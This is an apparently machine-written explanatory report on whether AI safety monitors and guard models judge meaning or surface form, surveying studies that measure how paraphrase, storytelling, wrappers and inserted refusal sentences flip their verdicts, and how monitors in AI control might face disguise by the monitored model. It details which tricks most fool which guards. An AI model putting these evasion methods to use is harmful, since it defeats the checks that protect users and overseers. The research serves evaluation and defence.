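# Do AI output monitors track meaning or surface form?

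## What would it mean for a monitor to track meaning?

An output monitor is a program that reads what an AI system receives, writes or does and returns a verdict on whether it is safe. Companies run such monitors alongside the large language models they offer to the public. Depending on the verdict, the surrounding software may cut off a reply, block an action or send a conversation to a human reviewer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term defence-in-depth for the general strategy of using several independent safeguards so that others remain when one fails.

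A monitor adds to that defence only if it recognises harmful content in the forms in which it appears. The same instructions can appear in plain English, in Swahili, in rhyme, as lines in a play or in a simple cipher, and a person who can read all of these would judge them alike. A program trained on examples may have learned to recognise the content of the harmful ones, or the vocabulary and layout they usually come in. These look the same on ordinary test data, and the difference shows only when someone changes the vocabulary and layout but keeps the content.

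### Where monitors sit and what they are for

A monitor can read the prompt before the chat model answers, or the response after the model writes it. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, calls these input moderation and output moderation. Some output monitors score the response as the model writes it, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and stop the response when the estimated harm crosses a threshold.

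Some replies can be judged only alongside the question. "About two spoonfuls" is fine advice on sugar in tea but could be terrible advice on something else. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), which introduces a fast monitor called ResponseGuard, defines the task as deciding whether a response is harmful given the request, but adds that the evidence of harm is usually in the response itself. That is plausible for ordinary traffic, but less so for people trying to get past the monitor. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic found some replies looked harmless to a monitor that could not see the prompt. Anthropic replaced its separate prompt monitor with an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the prompt. It checks the prompt alone first, then checks both as the response is generated in batches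 of tokens. In a later version, a classifier that needs less compute screens the traffic first and passes about a tenth of it to one that needs more. A false alarm from the first classifier therefore uses some extra computing time but does not cause a refusal.

AI agents carry out tasks by calling software tools, so they need a monitor that checks each call before it runs. A step-level guard reads the user's request, the record of the task so far and the proposed call, and it can block the call. *Safety Sentry* (2026) contrasts this with guards for chat, which treat safety as a property of text in isolation. The same command to delete a folder may come from the user's request or from a malicious web page's instructions to the agent.

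These monitors serve two purposes. In content safety, they keep people from getting harmful material or help out of a model. In AI control, they watch an AI system that may itself be untrustworthy. *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, a statement of research plans from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists real-time monitors among the safeguards against misuse and AI monitors among the tools of control. It also warns that safeguards against misuse "are not designed to resist intentional subversion by misaligned AIs". In content safety, a user chooses how to disguise harmful content, and the chat model at most goes along with it. In control, the system that writes the text might do the disguising, and it might know a good deal about the monitor.

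OpenAI already runs a control monitor on its own coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reported that over five months the monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity. It checks sessions after the fact, so it can reveal a problem but cannot prevent the action. Published benchmarks focus heavily on content safety. *BELLS-O*, for instance, covers three of the four systemic risks named in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and leaves out the fourth, loss of control, as not applicable to tests of such systems. Evidence that a monitor can detect what a user has disguised therefore applies only partly to control.

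### Guard models, prompted monitors and probes

Most published tests concern guard models, which are language models fine-tuned (trained further) to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard established this approach. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), Llama Guard moderates text by following an instruction that lists risk categories, and the same model checks both prompts and responses. ShieldGemma and WildGuard are other widely tested examples. Guard models tend to be small, often between one and nine billion parameters, because they have to run on every message.

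A prompted monitor is a general language model given a written instruction to judge safety, with no special training for the job. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) used Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 as prompted monitors. Each model filled in a short form on whether the user's request was malicious, whether a third party was attacking the agent, and how harmful the proposed action was. A combined score of 0.5 or more counted as a block.

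A linear probe works on something other than text. As a language model processes a passage, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each token. The probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned from labelled examples, adds them up and converts the total to a probability:

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w^{\top} a + b)$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are the learned weights and offset, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A reply has many tokens, so the designer has to decide how to combine their scores. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages over the whole text. Cunningham and colleagues average over a sliding window during training, so that one token with a stray high score does not cause a reply to be flagged. Probes on the monitored model need almost no extra compute,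 since that model has already computed the activations.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of neural networks, high probe accuracy means that the information being probed for is present in the activations. Low accuracy means either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it. Neither result establishes that the model uses the information.

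### A verdict is not a refusal

Developers train chat models themselves to refuse harmful requests. Much of the research on disguised requests measures how often that training fails, usually by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. This rate is no substitute for a monitor's miss rate, because a disguise that gets past the chat model's training may fail against the monitor, and vice versa. A low attack success rate may also mean that the chat model did not understand the requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) has a separate category for unclear outcomes, which includes such cases.

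A monitor may also have to judge whether a response is a refusal. *HaloGuard 2.0* notes that a refusal and a harmful answer can follow the same prompt but need opposite labels, which is why WildGuard has a separate output for whether the response refuses. *GLiGuard* (2026) goes further by changing the verdict on a response to safe whenever its refusal detector fires. That rule is sound as long as the detector responds to the whole answer. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a response can contain both refusal wording and harmful content, so the wording does not settle whether the response is harmful.

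### Invariance and separability

Researchers were testing text classifiers for sensitivity to form before chatbots were widely used. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a testing method that includes invariance tests, an idea borrowed from software engineering. The tester changes an input in a way that shouldn't change the correct answer, then counts how often the program's answer changes. This needs no labelled data, because it only compares the program's own answers before and after the change. Ribeiro and colleagues applied the test to commercial services that rate the sentiment of tweets about airlines. Replacing one place name with another changed the Google service's rating on 20.8% of tweets and the Amazon service's on 14.8%.

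Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, state the same condition for guard models. Let $a_0$ be a response, let $a_1$ to $a_n$ be paraphrases of it, and let $G$ be the guard model. The model is perfectly robust on this set if

$$\text{label}(G(a_i)) = \text{label}(G(a_0)) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The paper's opening example shows how far a real guard model can be from tracking meaning. On a scale where 1 is safe, the model scored one polite way of declining a request at 0.98 and another at 0.41, which is unsafe by the usual cut-off of 0.5.

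Invariance alone is too easy to satisfy, since a monitor that labelled everything safe would never change its verdict. Pinneri and Louizos saw a mild version of this when they trained guard models to give every paraphrase in a set the set's average score. Verdicts changed less often, but apparently because scores rose towards safe, and accuracy on a standard benchmark fell. They describe such a model as "robust in a trivial sense".

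Tracking meaning therefore also requires separability, which means that harmful and harmless items still get different verdicts after the transformation. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests hate speech detectors for this with 29 groups of short sentences. Eighteen groups contain hate, and eleven contain harmless sentences that share words or phrasing with the hateful ones, such as a sentence that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. Google Jigsaw's Perspective caught 98.6% of the sentences that state hatred outright, but it also flagged about 84% of those that quote hate to denounce it. SiftNinja, another commercial detector, left most of the denouncements unflagged but caught only 7.9% of the outright hatred. Each product did well on one kind of sentence, but neither reliably separated the two. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the design to ten languages.

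A monitor tracks meaning under a given transformation if its verdicts stay the same when the content does, and if harmful and harmless items remain separable in the new form. Both conditions are matters of degree and depend on the transformation. For example, a monitor might track meaning when text is translated into French but not when it is put into a cipher. The definition covers only behaviour, so it leaves open whether the monitor understands the content.

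### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 100 harmful texts, 100 harmless texts and three monitors, A, B and C. When the texts are written plainly, each monitor flags 90 of the harmful ones and 5 of the harmless ones. The tester then rewrites all 200 texts in a new style that keeps their content, and runs the monitors again. Recall is the share of harmful texts that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Recall minus the false-positive rate is a rough measure of separation, which is 100 points for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that flags both groups equally often.

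| Monitor and form | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, plain | 90% | 5% | 85 points |
| A, rewritten | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| B, rewritten | 30% | 3% | 27 points |
| C, rewritten | 86% | 6% | 80 points |

Monitor A reacts to form. It flags nearly everything in the new style, so its flags carry almost no information about content. Monitor B now misses most of the harmful texts and passes the harmless ones as before. Monitor C tracks meaning. A study that tested only harmful texts would find detection rates of 85% for A and 86% for C, so both would appear to have held up.

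Real monitors show A's pattern in milder form. Demirkiran and Ernstberger took actions proposed by AI agents and rewrote them from their original technical notation into shell commands, which are lines typed to an operating system. TS-Guard, a step-level guard trained on the original notation, flagged 7.8% of harmless actions before the rewrite and 29% after it. Its recall also rose by 6.6 points, which on its own would have looked like an improvement. But its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless actions correctly passed, fell from 0.903 to 0.829. In the table's terms, the difference between recall and the share of harmless actions flagged fell from about 81 points to 66.

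B's row has a second possible reading. Most monitors score each text and flag those above a cut-off. If the new style lowers every score by the same amount, recall collapses even though harmful texts still score higher than harmless ones, and a lower cut-off would repair the monitor. If the two groups now get much the same scores, no cut-off will help. AUROC distinguishes these cases because it does not depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. But a monitor with a good AUROC can still miss harmful texts if its operator has already fixed the cut-off and cannot tell in advance which style a message will arrive in.

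Even C's totals don't show how many verdicts changed. A drop from 90 to 86 could mean that four harmful texts became unflagged and the rest kept their verdicts, or that 14 became unflagged and all ten that were missed before became flagged. Over all 200 texts, anywhere from 5 to 35 verdicts could have changed. Only the flip rate, which compares each text's verdict with its earlier one, shows how many did.

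Flip rates need careful interpretation because researchers compute them in different ways. Demirkiran and Ernstberger report the share of individual verdicts that change. Pinneri and Louizos report the share of original responses for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict, a figure that grows with the number of paraphrases tried. If each paraphrase had an independent 2% chance of flipping a verdict, a set of ten would contain at least one flip about 18% of the time. The set-level figure is relevant when someone can keep rewording a text until a version passes, while the individual figure is relevant for ordinary users who write something once.

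The false-positive rates in the example are also far higher than a public service could accept. Cunningham and colleagues set the cut-off of their exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. Their final system flags 0.05% of live traffic. With a cut-off that strict, a smaller drop in score is enough for a harmful text to pass, so recall measured at a 5% false-positive rate may be a poor guide to recall in deployment.

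### What a sound test has to rule out

A changed verdict is evidence against a monitor only if the content really stayed the same, and studies vary greatly in how well they check this. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had the strongest check. One program produced their shell commands, another translated each one back, and all 6,764 rewritten actions matched the original exactly. Meaning in natural language can't be checked this exactly. Pinneri and Louizos used the same small language model to write the paraphrases and to judge whether they kept the original meaning. On a separate test of sentence similarity, the model was right about over 90% of the pairs it accepted as closely similar, so some changed verdicts may be correct responses to a changed meaning. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, a study that translated users' requests, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) had two models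 from different developers judge each version and added human review.

The labels need checking too. Röttger and colleagues had five trained annotators read every sentence. They dropped the 22 sentences on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, then dropped everything built from the same templates, 173 sentences in all. Checking labels is harder when a transformation removes detail. If a poem restates instructions too vaguely for anyone to follow, a monitor that flags the instructions and passes the poem has arguably made no mistake.

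The test also needs harmless items in the same disguise, for the reason monitor A illustrates. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of text with altered or encoded characters, gives the most complete account of such controls. Its harmless prompts match the harmful ones by topic, so a monitor cannot score well by reacting to the subject alone. Harmful prompts in standard collections also differ in length from harmless ones, so the researchers calculated how well a rule based only on length could have done with the same number of flags.

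Disguised text often comes in a wrapper, such as a note that what follows is in an unusual format, and a monitor might react to the note. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested plain, readable content in the same wrapper, and ran every prompt with no wrapper or encoding. Under one encoding, WildGuard flagged 25 of 100 harmful prompts, but it flagged 44 of 100 harmless plain prompts in the same wrapper and 45 with no wrapper. Without those comparisons, the 25 flags would have looked like partial success.

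Finally, monitors are noisy. Commercial models can return different verdicts on identical input, and trivial edits can change the verdict in borderline cases. A placebo edit, one that could not matter to any sensible reader, measures this noise. In their tool-call study, Demirkiran and Ernstberger added blank space after each action. On one of the two main test sets, this changed 4.1% of verdicts from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, and none from Gemini 3.8 Flash. They subtract a matching placebo rate from every flip rate they report. For their translation study, they also ran each hosted monitor three times. When the transformation inserts a sentence, the placebo can also be a sentence. Feng and colleagues, who inserted refusal phrases, also tried three sentences that contain no refusal, including a remark about the capital of France. These flipped WildGuard's verdict on 0.71%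 of harmful responses.

Sample size also limits how small a change we can detect. With 100 texts in each group, the standard error on a rate of 90% is three percentage points, so monitor C's fall from 90% to 86% would not be evidence of a real loss. The changes in A and B are far too large to be due to chance.

### Why form and content might come apart

The best-known reason to expect trouble is what Wei and colleagues, studying chat models, called mismatched generalisation. A language model first learns from an enormous and varied body of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range. The model therefore has abilities that its safety training doesn't cover, and in their 2023 tests leading chat models answered harmful requests that fell into this gap. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

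A monitor can fail to track meaning in two ways, because it is usually a different system from the chat model. A small guard model may be unable to read a form that the chat model handles easily. Or it may be able to read the form, but its fine-tuning never connected text in that form with a verdict. Both failures look like monitor B from the outside, but they need different repairs, since more training on verdicts will not help a monitor that cannot read the text. Zhang and colleagues examined the internals of two guard models to try to tell the two cases apart.

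Mismatched generalisation predicts missed harm, but it does not obviously predict monitor A, which flags harmless text because of its form. A likelier cause of monitor A's errors is a coincidence in the training data. Feng and colleagues found one with the opposite effect in WildGuard's training data, where all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful", so a model can learn that refusal wording means safety. By the same logic, if a developer adds disguised harmful texts to the training data but no harmless texts in the same disguise, a model can learn to treat the disguise itself as harmful.

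## Do verdicts change when only the wording, tone or format changes?

People often reword things without trying to hide anything. If a monitor's verdicts change with the wording, it can give different verdicts to two users who say the same thing in different words.

### Ordinary rewording

Pinneri and Louizos tested six open guard models: two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. Their prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and non-toxic machine-written statements about minority groups. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the responses and also wrote and checked the paraphrases. Each guard scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with the cut-off at 0.5.

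A trivial change can flip the verdict on a response that scores 0.52 but shouldn't flip the verdict on one that scores 0.95. Pinneri and Louizos therefore sorted the original responses into three bands by score and calculated each band's flip rate, the share of responses with at least one paraphrase that got the opposite verdict.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
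|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

Rewording flipped the verdict on fewer than 1% of the responses that guards had confidently rated safe, but guards passed a rewording of 36% to 75% of the responses they had confidently flagged as unsafe. The higher rates are only weak evidence that guards change their verdicts on harmful text, because the unsafe band probably holds very few responses. Before rounding, its rates include exactly 75%, exactly 60% and 35.71%, which match 3 in 4, 3 in 5 and 5 in 14, whereas a rate of 0.06% in the safe band requires at least 1,500 responses.

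The paraphrases are also imperfect. Qwen's figure of over 90% on the sentence-similarity test applies to a looser standard of similarity, or to the few pairs it was most confident about. At the level of similarity Pinneri and Louizos required, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent according to human ratings. Keeping only the pairs Qwen was at least 95% confident about raised this to 83%. Only about a quarter of all the pairs in that test were equivalent, whereas most deliberate paraphrases presumably are, so the filter probably did better in actual use. Still, there were so few responses in the unsafe band that a few bad paraphrases could explain much of the flip rate.

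Two further sets of paraphrases avoid this problem because people wrote and checked them. One contains ways to decline a request and the other contains ways to agree with a user. Llama Guard 3 8B gave every refusal an average score above 0.95, but the score depended heavily on the preceding prompt. After at least one prompt, a friendly suggestion to move on to another topic scored 0.98 lower than the standard refusal, which puts it close to zero. That is far below the 0.41 that an unnamed guard gave a polite refusal. An offensive prompt probably lowers the score of whatever follows it, even though these guards are told to judge only the answer.

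Guards for AI agents seem steadier under rewording, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that those whose verdicts moved at all moved more under translation.

### Training a guard to agree with itself

Pinneri and Louizos's remedy uses paraphrases again, this time as training data. It needs no human labels, unlike the more common practice of training on disguised examples that someone has marked as harmful or harmless. The guard scores every version in a set, a rule turns those scores into one shared target $\hat{p}$, and training moves each version's score towards the target. The loss is the average distance from it:

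$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

The choice of training target matters a lot. Suppose a guard scores five versions of one response 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, so it flags the first three and passes the other two. The mean is 0.52, and training towards it would make the guard pass all five because of two high scores. The median, 0.30, avoids that mistake here, but if one of the three low scores had been high, the median would have been high too.

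The skew-aware rule first converts each score to log-odds, $z = \log(p/(1-p))$, which spreads out scores near 0 and 1. It then uses the quartiles of these values to measure whether they have a longer tail on one side:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{Q_3 + Q_1 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

If a few versions look much safer than the rest (a long tail at the high end), the rule sets the target low, for example at the 25th percentile. If the long tail is at the low end, the rule sets the target at about the 75th percentile. For a roughly symmetric set, it uses about the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious. In the example, the skew is 0.85 and the target is 0.25, so the guard learns to flag all five versions.

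This rule is cautious only when most versions already score low, because the method uses no labels and can only move a guard's scores toward its own majority verdict. If three of the five versions of a harmful response get past the guard, the two low scores become the tail, the target moves to the 75th percentile, and the guard learns to pass all five.

Training towards the skew-aware target worked fairly well. On BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels, Pinneri and Louizos found that it raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points in five of the six guards and lowered it by 0.1 in the other. It also reduced the flip rate, averaged over the three bands, by between 45% and 81%. But ShieldGemma 9B's accuracy rose only to 49%, so a guard can become much more consistent and still be wrong about half the time. Training towards the mean lowered accuracy by roughly 1%, and the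 median did no better. With either of these two targets, some guards no longer scored any response in the paraphrase test as confidently unsafe.

To test whether the guards had learned to ignore form in general or only the kinds of rewording that Qwen produces, the researchers restyled responses as Shakespearean English, legalese, overwrought drama and pirate talk. None of these styles appeared in training. The table shows flip rates before and after training.

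| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58% → 37% | 84% → 75% | 6% → 10% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 85% → 27% | 91% → 82% | 13% → 17% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20% → 17% | 69% → 72% | 19% → 27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27% → 17% | 88% → 78% | 49% → 30% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42% → 18% | 84% → 56% | 10% → 4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 55% → 25% | 91% → 56% | 12% → 10% |

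Before training, rewriting the confidently safe responses in these styles flipped between 6% and 49% of the verdicts, compared with under 1% for ordinary paraphrases. If the guards were right about the originals, most of those flips are false alarms caused by the style. Training reduced 14 of the 18 flip rates. The other four rose: the safe band for both Llama Guards, and the safe and ambiguous bands for the larger Granite Guardian. The cautious targets may be responsible, since they push some scores towards unsafe, which can leave harmless text in an unfamiliar style closer to the cut-off.

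The before and after figures also describe different sets of responses, because training changes the scores that decide which band a response belongs to. Pinneri and Louizos's work on temperature scaling shows how large this effect can be. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds value by the same constant to correct overconfidence. It cannot move a score across 0.5, so it changes no verdicts, but it cut the flip rate in ShieldGemma's ambiguous band from 50% to 3% by moving responses between bands. The accuracy gains on BeaverTails are better evidence that the training had a real effect.

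### Retelling a response as a story

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, made larger changes of style and checked the results more carefully. They took 100 chat model responses that people had already labelled, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, a formal news item and a story. People then labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the old ones for all of the bullet lists and stories and for 99% of the news items, so the rewriting did not remove the harm.

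The tests covered three guard models and the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The table converts the storytelling results into recall and false-positive rates, with plain text listed first.

| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 88% → 64% | 22% → 14% | 66 → 50 points |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% → 30% | 10% → 4% | 40 → 26 points |
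| WildGuard | 98% → 88% | 12% → 6% | 86 → 82 points |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 96% → 98% | 12% → 18% | 84 → 80 points |

The false-negative rate (the share of harmful responses missed) rose by 0.24 for the HarmBench classifier and 0.20 for ShieldGemma. For WildGuard, the paper's text gives a rise of 0.12, but its table shows the rate going from 0.02 to 0.12, a rise of 0.10. All three judges also flagged fewer harmless responses, so part of the increase in misses comes from a general shift towards leniency, which a different cut-off might correct. That shift doesn't explain the full increase for the HarmBench classifier and ShieldGemma, because the gap between the shares of harmful and harmless responses they flagged also shrank by about 15 points. Llama Guard became stricter instead.

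Each group has 50 responses, so one response changes a group's rate by two percentage points. WildGuard's drop in recall comes from five responses, and its loss of separation amounts to two. Bullet points raised each judge's accuracy by one or two points, or one or two responses out of 100, which is no evidence of a benefit. The news style made little difference except to the HarmBench classifier, which missed six more harmful responses.

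Later studies test newer judges but change the text in other ways, so it is unclear whether current judges would still miss harmful content in a story. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues tested seven automated judges on Chinese responses to 8,877 questions, which they had transformed in 21 ways. No judge had both the highest recall and the lowest false-positive rate, and two kinds of acrostic lowered recall for all seven. Yang and colleagues also cite *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared judges' verdicts with 6,642 human-verified labels and found that the judges did substantially worse when several kinds of unfamiliar material occurred together.

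### Adding a sentence and leaving the rest alone

A judge might react to a detail lost in rewriting a response, even if the relabelling was careful. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a fixed sentence to the original response instead of rewriting it.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 general language models as judges that choose the safer of two responses. In one test, the two responses were identical except that one began with an apology and a refusal, so the right answer was a tie. Nine of the judges favoured the apologetic copy, GPT-4 Turbo almost every time. Command R tended to favour the other copy, and a larger model from the same family was unaffected. The effect was much smaller when the judges compared responses from two different models. In that test, adding an apology changed a model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points, and making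 the response longer without changing its content had little effect.

Monitors usually judge one response at a time. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, tested this setting with 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attacks on chat models. They added one of nine short wrappers before or after each reply and confirmed that every byte of the reply remained. They compared eight judges' verdicts with and without the wrapper. To measure noise, they had most of the judges score the same unaltered replies three times.

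Most judges' verdicts hardly changed, but two judges were markedly weaker against certain wrappers. When a wrapper opened with a token refusal, GPT-4o-mini passed 19.9% of the harmful replies it had previously flagged correctly, against a noise level of 0.5%. Llama Guard 4 passed 12.3% when a wrapper presented the reply as course material. Running Llama Guard 4 again would not have helped, since 11.9% flipped on all three repeats. OpenAI's open guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, was practically unaffected. No wrapper changed more than 1.2% of its verdicts, which is below its noise level of 1.5%.

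The verdicts that changed were mostly on prose. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on about a third of the replies about privacy violations and disinformation, but on none of those about malware and hacking. GPT-4o-mini also changed none of its 17 verdicts on malware and hacking. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends in with prose but not with code.

Zhou and colleagues reported wrappers that add only tone, such as a disclaimer or a moralising remark, separately from those that add a claim, such as a refusal or a mention of a course, because a claim might bear on the verdict. The tone-only wrappers flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, about a third as many as the wrappers that add a claim. These effects exceed the noise but did not pass the strictest statistical test, and the researchers call them suggestive. Tone sometimes helped.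 When a moralising ending was added, Llama Guard 4 flagged 16 harmful replies that it had missed and still flagged every one it had caught before.

Both kinds of wrapper leave the harmful text in place, so a flip to "safe" is a mistake. Annotators checked 100 flips and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. The other ten involved replies that the benchmark had wrongly labelled as refusals. The test is also limited because the replies come from old chat models, about 60% of them break off mid-sentence, and the panel included neither WildGuard nor ShieldGemma. In a separate test with longer additions, Eiras and colleagues found that WildGuard missed every harmful response surrounded by unrelated harmless text.

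### The refusal shortcut

Feng and colleagues tested whether refusal wording changes the verdicts of nine guard models from six families. They inserted one of three refusal sentences at the start, middle or end of a harmful response. They then measured the share of all harmful responses for which at least one of the three sentences turned a correct flag into a pass.

WildGuard's failure rate was 37.7% on its developers' own test set when the sentence came at the start. It caught 67.4% of those responses in their plain form, so someone who could try all three sentences would have cut its recall to about 30%. On a second test set, with the refusal at the end, the failure rate was 59.4%. Llama Guard 3 1B was also far more vulnerable when the sentence came at the end of a response than at the start, so the effect can't be explained by a guard reading only the first few words.

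More complete refusals had more effect. The words "I cannot" flipped 4.6% of WildGuard's verdicts on harmful responses, and a full sentence built on them flipped 21.4%. A fragment with no refusal in it flipped none. WildGuard therefore seems to respond to the idea of refusing, and not merely to a keyword, when it should be judging whether the response is harmful.

The pattern across guards fits the one-sided labels in WildGuard's training data. GuardReasoner, a family of guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict, was trained on a set in which 99.4% of refusals are labelled harmless. Its 1B and 8B versions failed on 21.7% and 16.0% of harmful responses. Two guards trained on Aegis2 or a dataset derived from it failed on 5.6% and 4.9%, hardly more than with control sentences that contain no refusal. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added responses that explain a danger, offer other help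 or change the subject, so its safe responses take many forms. The guards also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the data caused the difference. In the three families with two sizes, the smaller guard was worse by an average of 6 to 7.5 points.

Feng and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut without retraining the guards. Their method attaches an on/off switch to each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, and to each neuron in the layers that process one position at a time. If $M$ is the set of switches, training minimises

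$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{corr}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}}(M) + \lambda_{\text{sc}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{sc}}(1-M) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The first term rewards reproducing the guard's normal behaviour with only the components that stay on. The second rewards reproducing the mistaken verdicts with only the components that are off. The third keeps this second group small. Training used about 300 examples of the shortcut for most guards, along with 150 ordinary examples of refusal and compliance. The researchers then permanently disabled the second group, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of components.

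They applied this training to the seven guards not trained on Aegis2 data. The average failure rate with refusals at the start fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and WildGuard's fell from 37.7% to 2.9%. Training used only refusals at the start, but failures also fell with refusals in the middle and at the end. They also fell on BeaverTails, which was not used in training. The two GuardReasoner models improved least, and the smaller one still had a failure rate of 11.7%.

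The guards still recognised real refusals about as well as before. Feng and colleagues also report that the quality of ordinary verdicts held up, as measured by F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. F1 did stay about the same on average, but some guards produced more false positives. Working back from the published recall and F1 gives a false-positive rate that rose from 5.6% to 11.9% for Llama Guard 3 1B and from 2.6% to 6.4% for the 8B version. Part of the repair in these two guards is therefore that they flag more. WildGuard's false-positive rate rose only from 2.1% to 3.3%, far too little to explain so large a fall in failures.

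### Which failures come from the model and which from its instructions?

To separate the two, we can hold one fixed and vary the other. Zhou and colleagues gave several judges the same grading prompt and gave GPT-4o-mini two different ones. These are the flip rates for the wrapper that opens with a refusal:

| Judge | Grading prompt | Flip rate | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | general | 19.9% | 0.5% |
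| GPT-4o-mini | short, content only | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | general | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | general | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | none (its own format) | 8.3% | 0.3% |

The general prompt already included an instruction to ignore tone and a warning about replies that start with a refusal and then supply harmful detail. That was enough for Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, so GPT-4o-mini's failure can't be due to the prompt alone. A shorter prompt, which asks only whether specific and usable harmful content is present, cut the failure more than tenfold. The two prompts differ in several ways, and the study doesn't establish which difference caused the improvement.

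Changing only a judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same responses under 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. For responses from the chat model DeepSeek V3, the share graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Among prompts that differed only in surface wording, the gap still reached 20.1 points. Nearly all of this came from copyright, where verdicts moved by 39.6 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4, and harassment did not move at all. The wording of the instructions seems to matter most where people would also disagree about what counts as harm. Zhang had no human labels for these responses, so we can't say which prompt gave the best verdicts.

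Written instructions only partly change how judges decide. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges, three of them specialised in safety, written policies that departed from the usual idea of safety. One policy, for example, made any mention of self-harm acceptable and any mention of sexual content unacceptable. On a multilingual test set, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, though following the new policies would have changed more than 15%. Removing the standard policy altogether hardly affected their accuracy. But when the definitions stayed the same and the judges had to answer "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", they changed more than twice as many verdicts. They could evidently apply the new rules to a fair extent, but the boundary they had learned to associate with the word "safe" had held them back.

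The refusal shortcut in WildGuard and GuardReasoner is a fault of the guard models, because it fits their training data and disabling a small part of each model reduces it. The HarmBench classifier and ShieldGemma probably miss harmful content framed as a story for a similar reason, since both are fine-tuned for a fixed task, though nobody has traced these misses to particular training data. Llama Guard 4's weak spots are probably in the model too, as it had no grading prompt that could have caused them. An operator who finds such a fault will usually have to retrain, modify or replace the guard. With a prompted monitor, rewriting the instructions is worth trying first, because they can greatly reduce its sensitivity to tone and they determine many verdicts on disputed subjects such as copyright. They are much less likely to change what the model has learned to classify as unsafe.

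## Does verse, fiction or role-play that misleads a chat model also mislead its monitor?

A request written as a poem or as a scene in a play can differ from the plain version in almost every word, and it often gives the model a second task, such as continuing the story. Researchers have repeatedly measured how such disguises affect chat models, but far fewer have tested the separate monitors around those models. In those tests, monitors easily caught some disguises that get harmful answers out of most chat models, but other disguises got past both.

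### How often chat models answer

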